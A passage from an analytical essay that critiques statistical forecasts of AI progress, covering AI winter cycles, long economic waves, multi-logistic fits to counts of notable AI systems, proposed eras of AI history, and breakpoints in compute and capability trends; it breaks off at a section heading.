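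Luke Muehlhauser (2016) compared several histories of AI for the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy and found that they date its booms and winters differently. Some date the first winter from about 1973, when the American defence agency DARPA cut funding and the Lighthill report led Britain to end support for AI at all but two universities. One textbook dates a "dose of reality" from 1966, when an American committee found no prospect of machine translation for general scientific texts. The AI researcher Nils Nilsson called the years from about 1975 to 1985 "boomtimes", although they include the late 1970s, which another history counts as a winter.

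Muehlhauser also found that some early researchers had predicted machines with general, human-like intelligence. I. J. Good guessed in 1962 that machines would bring about an explosion in science by 1978, and Marvin Minsky wrote in 1967 that most of the problem of artificial intelligence would be solved within a generation. Muehlhauser places the peak of the hype between 1956 and 1973.

But two of the best-known examples of early optimism about AI are misleading. Herbert Simon wrote in 1960 that within twenty years machines could do any work a man can do, but in the same passage he expected people to keep an economic advantage in some manual work, problem-solving and face-to-face services. In 1970 *Life* magazine quoted Minsky as saying that machines would reach average human intelligence in three to eight years. He denied saying it, and other researchers accused the reporter of inventing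 quotations. A 1972 survey of 67 computer scientists is better evidence of ordinary opinion. In it, 27 percent expected adult human-level intelligence within 20 years, while 42 percent thought it would take more than 50 years.

The AI boom of the 1980s was mostly about narrow, commercially useful programs, whose sales helped the industry grow from a few million dollars in 1980 to billions in 1988. Muehlhauser knew of only three forecasts of human-level AI published between 1971 and 1992, and all three extrapolated from computing power. Researchers who remembered the earlier disappointment coined the phrase "AI winter" in 1984, near the height of the boom, to warn against overselling.

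These findings weaken the idea of a repeating cycle. The first boom relied largely on government money and hopes of general intelligence, while the second relied largely on products for companies. Both may be examples of the same process, in which investors and funders expect too much and then withdraw, but that process could follow any new technology and does not obviously recur at regular intervals.

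People infer from the two AI winters that another is due. In the cautious version of this argument, AI has been overhyped before, so enthusiastic forecasts should be treated with some skepticism. That is reasonable but gives no date. In the stronger version, the winters follow a timetable. If they began in 1974 and 1987, repeating the 13-year interval gives winters in 2000, 2013 and 2026. But 2013 was a year after a deep-learning program won a leading image-recognition contest and helped to start the present boom. Dating the first winter from 1966 instead gives a 21-year interval and winters in 2008 and 2029. The lengths of the booms also give conflicting dates. The first lasted about 17 years and the second about seven, so a boom that began in 2012 should end in 2029 or should have ended in 2019.

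Forecasters who predicted a slowdown in 2025 and 2026 had other reasons. Modis relied on the S-curve he fitted to the milestones, while Jin and colleagues fitted three overlapping waves to AI's history and expect the latest, deep learning, to decline. Both forecasts are about the pace of innovation. An AI winter usually means a loss of funding and interest, which can happen without a slowdown in innovation, and vice versa. A winter can also come when AI products are useful. The expert-system boom ended even though one system was saving the Digital Equipment Corporation an estimated $40 million a year by 1986.

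The long-wave scheme gives almost the opposite forecast for the mid-2020s. Grinin and colleagues wrote in 2017 that technology was in a slowdown that would end by the 2030s, which would put these years late in the slowdown and before the next acceleration.

### How much a few cycles can show

Two AI winters give only one interval between winters. We can estimate the length of the cycle from one interval, but not how much that length varies, so nobody can say whether a forecast of the next winter should be accurate to within one year or thirty.

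With two or more gaps, a standard formula gives a range for the next one:

next gap = average ± t · s · √(1 + 1/n)

Here n is the number of gaps and s is their standard deviation. The factor t allows for s being a poor estimate when there are few gaps. For a 95 percent range, t is 12.7 with two gaps, 4.3 with three and 3.2 with four. The formula favors the cyclical view because it assumes that the gaps vary around a fixed average. The table applies the formula to the starting dates above, using the middle of each range for the long waves and 1956, 1980 and 2012 for AI booms.

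| Cycle | Gaps between starts, in years | Average | 95 percent range for the next start |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI winters | 13 | 13 | cannot be calculated |
| AI booms | 24, 32 | 28 | any time up to 2128 |
| Computer generations | 8, 7, 6 | 7 | 1973 to 1983 |
| Perez's revolutions | 58, 46, 33, 63 | 50 | 1973 to 2069 |
| Long waves | 57.5, 45.5, 51.5, 43 | 49 | 2014 to 2060 |

The ranges for AI booms and Perez's revolutions are too wide to be useful. The range for long waves includes the 2030s, when Grinin and colleagues expect the new technologies to emerge, but it also includes all of the 2020s and 2050s. Only the computer generations give a narrow range, and that forecast was wrong, since Bell's fourth generation outlasted it by 27 years. Three similar gaps were not enough to show that the pattern would continue.

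Similar gaps can also arise by chance. If booms began at random times, with one in 1956, one in 2012 and one in between, the middle one would be equally likely to fall in any year of that period. For the two gaps to be at least as similar as 24 and 32 years, it would have to fall between 1980 and 1988, which is 8 years out of 56, or a one in seven chance. The near-regularity of AI booms is therefore hardly surprising. Whoever chooses the dates can also easily make the gaps more similar, for example by starting the expert-systems boom in 1982 instead of 1980.

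### Spectral tests of long waves

Economists have tried to overcome the shortage of dates by using annual figures for prices or output. Kondratiev fitted a long-term trend to each series, subtracted it and smoothed the remainder with a moving average. Critics objected that he used elaborate trend curves, often cubic, without explaining what they represented. The choice of trend affects which waves remain. Smoothing can also create apparent cycles, as Eugen Slutsky, who worked at Kondratiev's institute, showed in 1927 by taking moving averages of purely random numbers.

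Spectral analysis, a more systematic method, breaks a series into waves of different periods and measures the strength of each. In *A Spectral Analysis of World GDP Dynamics*, Korotayev and Tsirel applied it to the annual growth of world output from 1871 to 2007 and found a peak at 52 or 53 years. They report a significance of between 4 and 5 percent, just within the usual 5 percent standard. This means that data without such a cycle would produce a peak this strong about once in every 20 to 25 tries.

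The series contains 137 annual values but covers only about 2.6 cycles. The basic method compares waves that fit into the record a whole number of times, with periods of 137, 68.5, 46 and 34 years. The reported period of 52 or 53 years falls between 46 and 68.5, so the record can't determine it nearly that precisely.

Unusual events also have a large effect on such a short record. Growth varied far more between 1914 and 1946 than before or after, so Korotayev and Tsirel repeated their analysis after replacing the figures for the world wars and their immediate aftermath with averages. The long cycle was still there, but in both versions a cycle of 13 to 15 years was even clearer. They admit that this shorter cycle may only reflect the gaps between the First World War, the Great Depression and the Second World War. The long cycle could also reflect particular events, since the record has room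 for only two or three such cycles and one exceptional boom in the 1950s and 1960s makes up a large part of it.

Earlier tests gave mixed results. Most researchers agree that prices followed long waves until the Second World War, but the pattern then disappeared. Thomas Kuczynski found a cycle of about 60 years in world production but could not rule out chance. Rainer Metz reported long waves in 1992 but later withdrew the finding. Several other teams found none in the output of individual countries, but Cesare Marchetti and his colleagues found waves in energy use and transport. Grinin and colleagues acknowledge that most mainstream economists deny that regular cycles exist, and they cite a standard textbook with a section called "Economic Fluctuations are Irregular and Unpredictable".

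Korotayev, Bilyuga and Shishkina (2020), in *Which Countries Generate Kondratieff Waves in Global GDP Growth Rate Dynamics*, concluded that developing countries have replaced rich ones as the source of the Kondratieff wave in world growth. If so, even the two or three cycles on record may not be repetitions of the same process.

### Cycles in an accelerating world

A fixed period is also hard to reconcile with accelerating progress. Heylighen argues in *Accelerating Socio-Technological Evolution* that innovation follows a regular cycle only if each major innovation waits until the previous one has spread through society, and if that spread always takes about the same time. He doubts both conditions, because many innovations arrive at once and they spread at different speeds. Mobile phones and the Web, for example, appeared at about the same time, but outside the United States phones spread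 much faster because they were cheaper and easier to use. And if better communication helps all innovations spread faster, any typical delay must shrink.

The usual reply is that cycles can ride on a rising trend, and Heylighen accepts that this is possible. Suppose a quantity y grows exponentially at the rate k, with a wave of period P added to its logarithm:

log y = k·t + A·sin(2πt/P)

growth rate = k + (2πA/P)·cos(2πt/P)

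If y grows by an average of 3 percent a year and a 50-year cycle raises or lowers that rate by up to one percentage point, growth varies between 2 and 4 percent and y never falls. Long-wave researchers similarly describe downswings in output as periods of slower growth with only brief declines. In this example, the cycle never moves y more than about 8 percent from its trend, while the trend multiplies y by about 4.5 over one cycle. A forecaster predicting the level of technology decades ahead would therefore learn much more from the trend than from the phase of the cycle.

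The reply also does not explain the period. If the period shrinks by a constant ratio, the waves converge on a date, as Schmidhuber's milestones do, and the forecast is as sensitive to that ratio as his. Heylighen mentions Coren's model of this kind, in which ever shorter and steeper S-curves end in a singularity, but he thinks real innovations differ too much in size and speed to follow it. He expects fluctuations that look almost random and become more frequent over time. The starting dates are inconclusive, because the gaps between long waves shorten slightly, from 57.5 years to 43, but Perez's last gap is her longest.

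Heylighen finds long waves more plausible for earlier centuries, when there were fewer inventions at any one time and they spread at a slow, nearly constant speed. If those conditions made the old waves regular, their period is a poor guide to the next one.

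## Forecasts from several overlapping waves of AI

Jin and colleagues model AI progress as a sum of logistic curves, one for each wave. Each curve in this multi-logistic model has its own size, date and speed, so the waves can differ in length. The researchers start from the familiar history of three AI booms separated by two winters, and conclude that the present boom was growing fastest in about 2024 and will fade by 2035 to 2040 unless a new theory revives it.

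### Three curves added together

The data are a running total of famous AI systems from 1950 to 2023, with values for 60 of those years. The model is

L(t) = a₀ + Σ aᵢ / (1 + exp(−(t − mᵢ)/wᵢ)), for waves i = 1, 2 and 3

Each wave has a ceiling a, a midpoint m and a width w, and a larger width means a more gradual rise. The constant a₀ is a baseline whose value the paper doesn't report. The published error scores match a model with nine adjustable constants, three per wave, so Jin and colleagues probably fixed the baseline in advance.

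They fit the constants by damped least squares, which starts with a guess, calculates how a small change in each constant would affect the errors, adjusts the constants, and repeats until the sum of the squared errors stops falling.

| Wave | Ceiling (systems) | Midpoint | Width | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 15 | 1957.25 | 2.25 | 1950–1965 |
| Second | 63 | 1993.25 | 7.32 | 1967–2020 |
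| Third | 1,665 | 2024.46 | 4.33 | 2009–2040 |

The durations come from the widths, because the standard deviation of a logistic curve's bell-shaped slope is πw/√3. For the third wave,

σ = π · 4.33/√3 ≈ 7.86 years

Jin and colleagues treat a wave as lasting from two σ before its midpoint to two σ after it. Two σ is about 15.7 years, which gives a span of 2009 to 2040.

The 2040 end date depends on the convention that a wave ends two σ after its midpoint. At that point, a logistic curve has reached 97 percent of its ceiling and is growing at about a tenth of its top speed. If a wave ended after one σ, at 86 percent of the ceiling, the third wave would end in 2032; after three σ, it would end in 2048. Growth slows gradually from the middle of 2024, with no abrupt change in 2040, and the total never falls. Jin and colleagues expect the total number of famous systems to roughly double between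 2023 and 2040, so the field would produce about as many in those 17 years as in the previous seventy.

### How well the waves match the history

The second wave does not fit the booms and winters that inspired the model well. It is already under way during the first winter and rises fastest in 1993, which popular histories treat as the end of the second.

Part of the reason may be what the data include. The series comes from the database of Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI. According to Epoch AI's *Inclusion*, a model must have a learning component to enter the database. Most expert systems followed rules that people had written, so the count leaves out much of the activity behind the 1980s boom.

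Jin and colleagues also fitted separate curves to systems from universities, from companies and from collaborations between the two. These waves are even harder to interpret as generations of technology. The academic series has a reasonable second wave, from 1975 to 1997, but the second wave in the company series runs from 1950 to 2046 and outlasts the third by 13 years. The fitting procedure probably used a very wide curve to account for a small number of early systems spread over many years.

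Early data is also limited. Epoch AI describes its coverage before 2010 as quite sparse and takes the entries mainly from textbooks and reviews. The first two waves together have a ceiling of 79 systems, so the evidence that AI comes in waves depends on a few dozen systems that later authors considered notable.

### A close rival with a different future

Jin and colleagues compared their model with several others. Two of their scores are already familiar, R² and the idea of a percentage error. The third, AIC, combines the size of the errors with a penalty for each extra constant, and lower is better:

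AIC = N · ln(average squared error) + 2 × number of constants

N is the number of data points, here 60.

| Model of the total | R² | AIC | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three waves | 0.9996 | 168.55 | 3.4% |
| Log-periodic power law | 0.9995 | 168.88 | 15.4% |
| One logistic curve | 0.9847 | 371.08 | 49.8% |
| Exponential | 0.9452 | 443.68 | 34.7% |

The log-periodic power law, which Jin and colleagues take from research on financial markets, is almost level with their own model on the first two scores. Its usual form is

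y(t) = A + B·(t_c − t)^p · [1 + C·cos(ω·ln(t_c − t) + φ)]

The important constant is t_c, the critical date. The logarithm inside the cosine makes the oscillations faster and faster as t approaches t_c. Depending on the exponent p, the curve either goes to infinity or becomes infinitely steep at that date. The formula doesn't apply after t_c.

The three-wave model and its rival fit the past almost equally well, but their forecasts differ sharply. The three-wave model's typical error is about 3.5 systems and its rival's is about 3.7, out of a total that had reached roughly 770 by 2023. The AIC difference of 0.33 means that the data support the rival about 85 percent as well as the three-wave model. In the three-wave model, growth has just passed its peak and will level off. The rival belongs to a family of curves in which growth runs away at a critical date. Jin and colleagues don't publish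 the date from their fit, so readers can't tell whether the rival forecast was for 2030 or 2100.

The AIC scores aren't exact enough to decide between models this close. With the usual seven constants, the log-periodic curve should have an AIC of about 171, given its other error score. For academic systems, the two published scores can't both be right under the paper's own formulas, however many constants the model has. These look like small errors, and correcting the log-periodic score would slightly increase the three-wave model's lead.

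The percentage error is a better argument for the three-wave model, whose error is less than a quarter of the log-periodic curve's. The three-wave model fits the whole record more closely, including decades in which the log-periodic curve fits poorly. But the score weights all years equally, and an error of one system is 20 percent when the total is five and about 0.1 percent when it is 770. The advantage therefore comes mostly from the early decades, and a close fit to those years is little help in choosing between a plateau and a runaway in the 2030s.

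Jin and colleagues also say that the exponential's poor scores strongly refute the view that AI will keep growing exponentially. But the test was harsher than necessary, because the scores match those of a curve with only one adjustable constant, whereas an ordinary exponential has two, its starting value and its growth rate. Even so, the exponential has a smaller percentage error than the single logistic curve. A single exponential probably describes seventy years of AI poorly, but growth within the present wave could still be exponential.

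### Why running totals fit so well

All these R² values are high partly because the data are cumulative. A running total can't fall, and each value includes all the earlier ones, so the ups and downs of individual years almost disappear. Suppose a field alternates between producing 5 and 15 systems a year for twenty years. A straight line fitted to the running total would have an R² of more than 0.99, although one fitted to the yearly figures would explain almost none of the variation.

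The AI data show a similar pattern. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* gives Epoch AI's yearly counts of notable models from a later version of the database: 55 in 2017, 37 in 2018, 68 in 2019 and 50 in 2020. Over the ten years to 2023, the yearly increases in the three-wave curve account for about three quarters of the variation in these counts. That is a respectable fit, but much weaker than the 0.9996 for the running total.

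AIC is also less reliable for cumulative data, because this form of it treats the errors in different years as independent. If the compilers miss five systems in 2012, every later total is five too low. Sixty running totals therefore contain much less information than sixty independent measurements, so small differences in AIC are even weaker evidence than usual.

### How uncertain the ceiling is

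A logistic curve is almost straight near its midpoint, with a slope of a/(4w), or about 96 systems a year for the third wave. So the last few years of data determine the slope quite well but can't separate the ceiling from the width, since a higher ceiling with a larger width gives nearly the same slope. Earlier years help separate the two, but not much when the ceiling changes by only a fifth.

For example, a third wave with a ceiling of 2,000, a width of 4.6 and a midpoint at 2025.9 stays within five systems of the published curve in every year up to 2023, a gap roughly the size of the model's own errors. But by 2040 the alternative is almost 300 systems higher.

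The separate curves for universities, companies and collaborations have a much lower combined ceiling than the curve for the total, although Jin and colleagues used the same data, kind of curve and method for both. In 2023 the three separate curves add up to 768 systems, and the total curve gives 771. But the separate curves eventually level off at a combined 1,255, while the total curve levels off at 1,743. For the years from 2024 to 2040, the separate curves imply about 480 new systems and the total curve implies about 930.

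Their 95 percent confidence band doesn't reflect this uncertainty because its formula, a version of the one for a straight line, has no term for an error in the ceiling. The band's margin in 2040 is at most about three systems, while their two sets of curves differ by about 450.

The midpoint is also suspicious because Sandberg and colleagues found that logistic fits tend to put the midpoint close to the date of the forecast. Here it falls a year and a half after the data end in 2023.

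### The checks with papers, chips and Internet users

Jin and colleagues checked their result against the number of AI papers on arXiv, a website where researchers post papers before publication. They fitted one logistic curve to the running total for 2008 to 2023, since those years fall almost entirely in the third wave. The curve had a midpoint of 2024.88 and a width of 3.09, which puts the point two σ after the midpoint in 2036. This is close to their first result and is probably why they put the end of the wave at 2035 to 2040.

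The agreement suggests that the slowdown isn't caused by how Epoch AI chooses famous systems, because the paper counts don't require anyone to judge whether a paper is notable. But both series are running totals that end in 2023, and the same bias affects both fits. Of the nine paper counts, for the field as a whole and eight subfields, seven have a midpoint within two and a half years of the end of the data. The curve for language research grows fastest in early 2022, before the release of ChatGPT. Paper counts also measure how much research people publish, which can level off while the results improve.

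As a second check, Jin and colleagues fitted logistic curves to two resources that deep learning needs, data and computing power. They used the number of Internet users as a proxy for data and the average number of transistors in new graphics processors as a proxy for computing power. Both curves approach their ceilings after 2035. The number of Internet users has to level off because the population is limited. The transistor count is a poor guide to the computing power available for AI, because developers can buy more chips as well as better ones. Stanford HAI estimates that the world's total AI computing capacity has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. A shortage of money or electricity might end that growth well before or after individual chips reach their limit.

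### The counts since 2023

Two full years of data have become available since the forecast. The table compares Stanford HAI's reported counts with the yearly increases implied by the published curve and by the alternative curve, which has a third-wave ceiling of 2,000.

| Year | Published curve | Ceiling of 2,000 | Notable models counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 86 | 87 | 91 |
| 2023 | 91 | 95 | 119 |
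| 2024 | 95 | 102 | 98 |
| 2025 | 96 | 106 | 95 |
| 2026 | 95 | 108 | – |
| 2030 | 70 | 94 | – |
| 2035 | 31 | 50 | – |

Jin and colleagues' published curve implies 191 new systems in 2024 and 2025 together, very close to the actual count of 193. Extending the growth in yearly counts from 2014 to 2023, about 15 percent a year, would have given 137 in 2024 and 158 in 2025. But a constant forecast of about 100 systems a year would have been nearly as accurate as the curve. The curve is almost straight in these years, so the counts test its slope but not its ceiling. A stronger test will be whether the count falls to 70 a year by 2030, as the curve implies.

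The running total also fits the curve, which implies about 960 systems by the end of 2025 and roughly 1,060 by the end of 2026, leaving out the small baseline. Malik (2026) found 981 entries in Epoch AI's file of notable models in March 2026 for a student project, *CPSC 573 Final Project*. A complete figure for 2026 doesn't exist yet.

The forecast for the total was good despite large errors in its parts. For 2025, the separate curves imply 48 systems from companies, 19 from collaborations and 10 from universities, while Stanford HAI reports 87, 5 and 1. The fitted curve for companies rises fastest in late 2022 and never exceeds about 52 systems a year, so the forecast for the group that builds most notable AI failed within three years. Changes in how Epoch AI classifies developers could explain some of the difference, but hardly all of it.

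Even the counts aren't a reliable test, because the database has changed since Jin and colleagues used it. Our World in Data's *Annual number of AI systems by researcher affiliation* (2025) reports that under the earlier rules, a paper with more than 1,000 citations was notable, and the compilers made a "subjective selection" of systems from 2020 onward. Epoch AI's threshold is now 5,000 citations. A model can also qualify through its training cost, number of users, performance or historical importance, or because the staff consider it equally notable.

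Counts for past years also change, because Epoch AI adds entries almost daily, including older models that it has only recently recognised as notable (Epoch AI, *Database updates*). For example, Stanford HAI's *AI Index 2025* (2025) counted 40 notable American models for 2024. The next edition counted 50 for 2025 and described this as a decrease, so the figure for 2024 must have risen above 50. The counts for 2024 and 2025 in the table will probably rise too, so the close match with the curve may not last.

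### What a count of systems measures

A count gives every system on the list the same weight, so GPT-4 adds as much as a model that set a record on a minor benchmark. This is a weaker form of Modis's assumption that all milestones are equally important, applied to hundreds of events instead of the 28 in his first canonical list or the 14 in his later one.

The training-cost rule makes the count even harder to interpret. A model qualifies if training it cost more than a million dollars or 1 percent of the cost of the most expensive model so far, whichever is greater. As the largest models become more expensive, this threshold rises, so the number of qualifying models could stay constant or fall while spending and performance continue to grow.

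The count can fall for similar reasons even when the counting rules stay fixed. Gilbert + Tobin's *2024 in AI globally*, a law firm's summary of the 2025 index, lists larger training runs and the difficulty of developing new approaches as possible reasons for the drop in 2024. Difficulty developing new approaches would support Jin and colleagues, but larger training runs would mean only that developers were putting more resources into fewer models.

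Counting all models instead of only notable ones can reverse the trend. Malik's figures for all the models in the database are 520 for 2023, 946 for 2024 and 538 for 2025. The total rose by 82% in 2024, while the number of notable models fell from 119 to 98. Delays in recording new models may have lowered the figure for 2025.

### Whether a new wave has begun

Jin and colleagues' forecast applies only if no fundamental breakthrough occurs. They expect one eventually, and call themselves pessimistic in the short term and optimistic in the long term. In their model, each wave begins before the previous one ends, so a fourth could already be under way without affecting the total much. For example, the third wave had reached only about 46 systems by 2009, the year they say it began.

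Jin and colleagues consider large language models a natural extension of deep learning and therefore part of the third wave. *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* instead models METR's time horizons with separate curves for base models and reasoning. It puts the midpoint of the base-model curve just after September 2024, when OpenAI released its first reasoning model. That midpoint is within months of the one Jin and colleagues give for all of deep learning. But in the two-curve model, reasoning drove most of the improvement over the next two years, so a forecaster who had fitted only the first curve would have predicted a slowdown just as the second began to matter.

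Neither paper derives the number of waves from a theory of how AI advances. Jin and colleagues chose three based on the history of AI booms and winters, and a forecaster who counted reasoning as a separate wave would get a different ceiling from the same record. Their forecast is also hard to refute because it assumes that no new theory arrives. If the count doesn't level off by 2040, they can say that one did. To prevent this, they would have to specify in advance which advances count as a new theory and which merely extend deep learning.

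## Dividing measured AI progress into eras

Forecasters who divide AI progress into eras, for example by saying that reasoning models began a new wave, set the boundaries in one of two ways. Some use their judgement about which technology was dominant. Others use a statistical procedure to find the breakpoint in a measured series, such as test scores, which is the date when the trend changes slope. Both kinds of era can support a forecast by suggesting how long the present era will last or which growth rate to extend.

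### Five eras since 1943

*Punctuated Equilibria in Artificial Intelligence*, by Mark Baciak, Thomas Cellucci and Deanna Falkowski, takes the names of most of its eras from the history of life on Earth.

| Era | Years | Length | Event that ended it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abiogenesis | 1943–1956 | 13 years | Dartmouth conference |
| Paleozoic (symbolic AI) | 1956–1986 | 30 years | Collapse of expert systems |
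| Mesozoic (statistical AI) | 1986–2012 | 26 years | AlexNet |
| Cenozoic | 2012–2017 | 5 years | The transformer |
| Generative AI | 2017– | at least 9 years | – |

The Dartmouth conference launched AI as a field, and AlexNet, a deep-learning program, won a 2012 image-recognition contest.

The lengths of the eras don't follow a pattern. The second era was more than twice as long as the first, the third was slightly shorter, and the fourth was very short. A forecast in 2017 that eras would keep getting shorter would have been wrong, because the present one has already lasted about four years longer than the fourth. The four completed eras lasted 18.5 years on average, but they vary so much that the formula for the next gap, applied earlier to cycles, gives a 95 percent range for the end of the present era that extends to about 2077.

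The boundaries are also debatable. The paper's table ends the symbolic era in 1986 with the collapse of expert systems, but its discussion attributes the same boundary to the revival of backpropagation, the standard method for training neural networks. The expert-systems industry was still growing in 1986. Moving the boundary to 1993, when popular histories end the second AI winter, would change the lengths of the eras on either side from 30 and 26 years to 37 and 19. The eras since 1956 would then seem to shrink steadily up to 2017. *The Institutional Scaling Law* (Baciak and Cellucci, 2026), a companion paper, acknowledges that the scheme is retrospective and that its boundaries involve judgement.

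Baciak and colleagues divide the generative era into four epochs. The second begins with GPT-3 in June 2020, the third with ChatGPT in November 2022 and the fourth with o1 in September 2024. o1 was OpenAI's first reasoning model, meaning that it works through a problem in steps before answering. The first three epochs lasted about 36, 29 and 22 months. If they had kept shrinking in the same proportion, the fourth would have ended in about February 2026. But in March 2026 Baciak and colleagues still placed the present in the fourth epoch.

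Their argument that transitions are speeding up relies on a mistaken comparison. They write that the interval from GPT-3 to o1 was less than half the interval from AlexNet to the transformer, but the intervals were just over four years and a little under five. The first also spans two epochs, while the second is a whole era. Their comparison of methods for teaching a trained model to follow instructions has a similar problem. By their account, one method dominated for about 18 months and the next for about 12, and variants of the current one now evolve within weeks. But the current method had been dominant for more than a year by then, and new variants of a method naturally appear more often than new methods.

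### A numerical rule for transitions

The paper also offers a rule that could replace some of this judgement. Suppose that every AI system in use belongs to one of several types, and that pᵢ is the share of use that goes to type i. The entropy of these shares is

H = −Σ pᵢ · ln pᵢ

H is zero if one type accounts for all use, and it is highest if every type has an equal share. A transition occurs whenever H rises faster than a critical rate λ:

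dH/dt > λ

Baciak and colleagues leave calibrating this rule to future work. They give no value for λ and don't calculate H for any date, so they have no numerical basis for their statement that the launch of ChatGPT far exceeded the threshold. They suggest estimating H from surveys and AI companies' server traffic. Such data might cover the last few years, but nobody could reconstruct them for 1956 or 1986, when the older eras supposedly ended.

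Better data would not solve every problem. Suppose an old technology has 90 percent of use and a new one has 10 percent, so H is 0.33. As the new technology spreads, H rises to 0.69 when the shares are equal, then falls back to 0.33 when the new one reaches 90 percent. The rule can therefore detect only the first half of a takeover, and someone who measured H only at the start and end would find no change. H also depends on how finely the analyst divides the types. If a company splits its one model into four similar versions, H rises even though the technology is the same.

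The rule doesn't reproduce the paper's own boundaries either. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released a reasoning model that matched o1 on several tests at a reported training cost of less than $6 million. The chipmaker Nvidia lost about $589 billion in market value in a day. Baciak and colleagues say this event met their criterion for a transition, but they don't start a new epoch there.

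### Forecasts of the next era

They expect an epoch called "Noogenesis" to begin between about 2026 and 2030, with AI systems that make discoveries and improve themselves independently. In March 2026 they judged that five necessary conditions were largely in place, including AI systems that work for hours without help and a thirtyfold fall in the price of using models over three years. They had not yet seen systems that redesign themselves in a closed loop or systems that set their own goals, the two conditions they consider sufficient. They regard closed-loop redesign as the best leading indicator of the epoch.

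The next full era has no forecast date and would require a change in the underlying technology as great as the arrival of the transformer. Candidates include brain-like chips, quantum computing, and state-space models, whose computation grows in proportion to the length of a text instead of its square. Baciak and colleagues list four developments that could mark the change. One is AI that redesigns itself, which could also begin a new epoch instead of a new era. Another, human-level general intelligence, might come from transformers without any change in the underlying technology. These overlaps make the forecast difficult to check, even in hindsight.

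### Eras in computing power

Other researchers have looked for eras in the number of calculations used to train a model, which they can estimate. In *AI and Compute* (2018), OpenAI reported that this number had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012 for the largest training runs. In an update to the post, OpenAI contrasted this with an earlier era in which it had doubled about every two years, roughly in step with Moore's law.

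In *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning*, Sevilla, Heim and colleagues (2022) used a larger collection of models and found three eras. The computing power used to train models doubled about every 20 months until around 2010 and about every 6 months after that. In late 2015 a separate group of very large models appeared, which used 10 to 100 times as much computing power as the others and doubled about every 10 months. The third era overlaps with the second because ordinary models continued alongside the large ones, so it is defined by a kind of model as well as by a date.

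Later models fit neither OpenAI's 3.4-month doubling rate nor the 10-month rate well. The data published with Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* include estimates of 3.1 × 10²³ calculations for GPT-3 in May 2020 and 5 × 10²⁶ for Grok 4 in July 2025, a 1,600-fold increase, or one doubling every 5.8 months. Grok 4 would have used about 170 times the estimated amount if growth had followed the 3.4-month rate, and less than a twentieth of it at the 10-month rate.

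The result depends on the last model chosen: ending with GPT-5 in August 2025 instead gives a doubling time of about 8 months. Either way, OpenAI's rate, which came from six years of data, did not last, and the slower trend that Sevilla and colleagues found in large models resumed.

### The breakpoint of April 2024

Computing power is an input to AI, so its growth doesn't show directly how fast the results improved. For that, the best-known breakpoint comes from the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, or standard tests, into a single score for each model. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, developed the method with 179 models and 38 benchmarks. They assume that

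expected score = 1 / (1 + exp(−α·(C − D)))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α measures how sharply scores rise with capability. If C equals D, the model should score 50 percent. Since many models are tested on several benchmarks, the method can place an old, easy benchmark and a new, hard one on the same scale. It doesn't use release dates, so any trend over time comes from the scores.

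Their search for a change of slope found one in April 2024, when progress at the frontier rose from 0.352 to 0.689 units a year, or 1.95 times as fast. Epoch AI repeated the analysis with data up to December 2025, on a scale where Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. It used the model

y(t) = a + b·t + c·max(0, t − τ)

The slope is b before the date τ, when the last term is zero, and b + c after it. The two lines meet at τ. Epoch AI tried 5,000 possible dates for τ, fitted the other three constants for each, and kept the date with the smallest sum of squared errors. The best-fitting date was 8 April 2024, with a slope of 8.3 points a year before it and 15.5 after.

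The fit uses only the 17 models that set a new record when they came out. In the published scores, progress before the break was uneven. The record rose by almost 15 points in just over three months, from Gopher in December 2021 to GPT-3.5 in March 2022, then by less than 9 points over the next two years, to GPT-4 Turbo in April 2024. A forecaster who started with GPT-3.5 would get a slope of about 4 points a year before the break, and progress would seem to have sped up nearly fourfold instead of twofold. The early scores are also very uncertain. GPT-4's score of 125.8, for example, has a range from 114.6 to 132.7.

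Epoch AI estimated the uncertainty by resampling its data and repeating the fit. The 90 percent range is 1.3 to 3.1 times for the speed-up and March 2023 to August 2024 for the date. Baciak and colleagues cite the breakpoint as independent evidence for their scheme, but their two nearest boundaries, ChatGPT and o1, both fall outside the date range. They treat the April date as an early sign of the September transition. They could equally have treated a break shortly after September as a delayed effect, so the agreement is weak evidence. The index also rose by 8 points a year during the slower period, whereas a theory of punctuated equilibrium requires stasis.

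### Why searching for a break exaggerates its significance

A model with a breakpoint always fits at least as well as a straight line, because it can become one by setting c to zero. The test is whether it fits better by more than chance would explain. Suppose a forecaster chooses one date in advance and uses the usual 5 percent standard. A perfectly steady trend with random noise will then appear to have a break one time in twenty. If the forecaster tries ten dates, and the results are independent, the chance that at least one will pass is

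1 − 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 40 percent

Trying 5,000 possible break dates amounts to more than one test but far fewer than 5,000 independent tests, because neighbouring dates give almost the same fit. The usual significance level therefore doesn't apply to the best-fitting date. The remedy is to simulate many steady trends with realistic noise, run the whole search on each, and count how often it finds a break at least as large as the one in the real data.

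Ho and colleagues ran a similar test of their own rule, which counts a trend as accelerating if the slope after the best breakpoint exceeds the earlier slope by a set factor. In simulated data with no acceleration, the rule produced a false positive 38 percent of the time on average, and between 14 and 54 percent depending on the noise and the period covered. They recommend treating a positive result as a reason to investigate further. In the real data, the later slope was 1.95 times the earlier one, just short of the factor of 2 they were using. Baciak and colleagues nevertheless describe the break as statistically significant.

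Epoch AI compared the two models using AIC and BIC, a similar score that penalises extra constants more heavily. Lower scores are better, and the model with a break scored lower on both AIC (43.6 against 48.8) and BIC (47.0 against 50.4). These scores count the date of the break as one constant, but choosing the best of thousands of dates gives a curve more freedom than an ordinary constant does. If the date counted as three constants, the model with a break would still have the better AIC (47.6 against 48.8) but the worse BIC (52.7 against 50.4). The evidence favours an acceleration but isn't conclusive. Epoch AI also didn't compare the break with a smooth curve that gradually gets steeper.

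The choice between one trend and two has a large effect on forecasts. In the paper that reports the break, Ho and colleagues extrapolate to October 2028 with a single slope of 0.55 units a year. That slope adds 1.65 units over three years, while the slope after the break would add 2.07. By their formula for converting capability into METR's time horizon, the steeper slope would make the forecast horizon almost five times as long.

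### Testing the acceleration on later data

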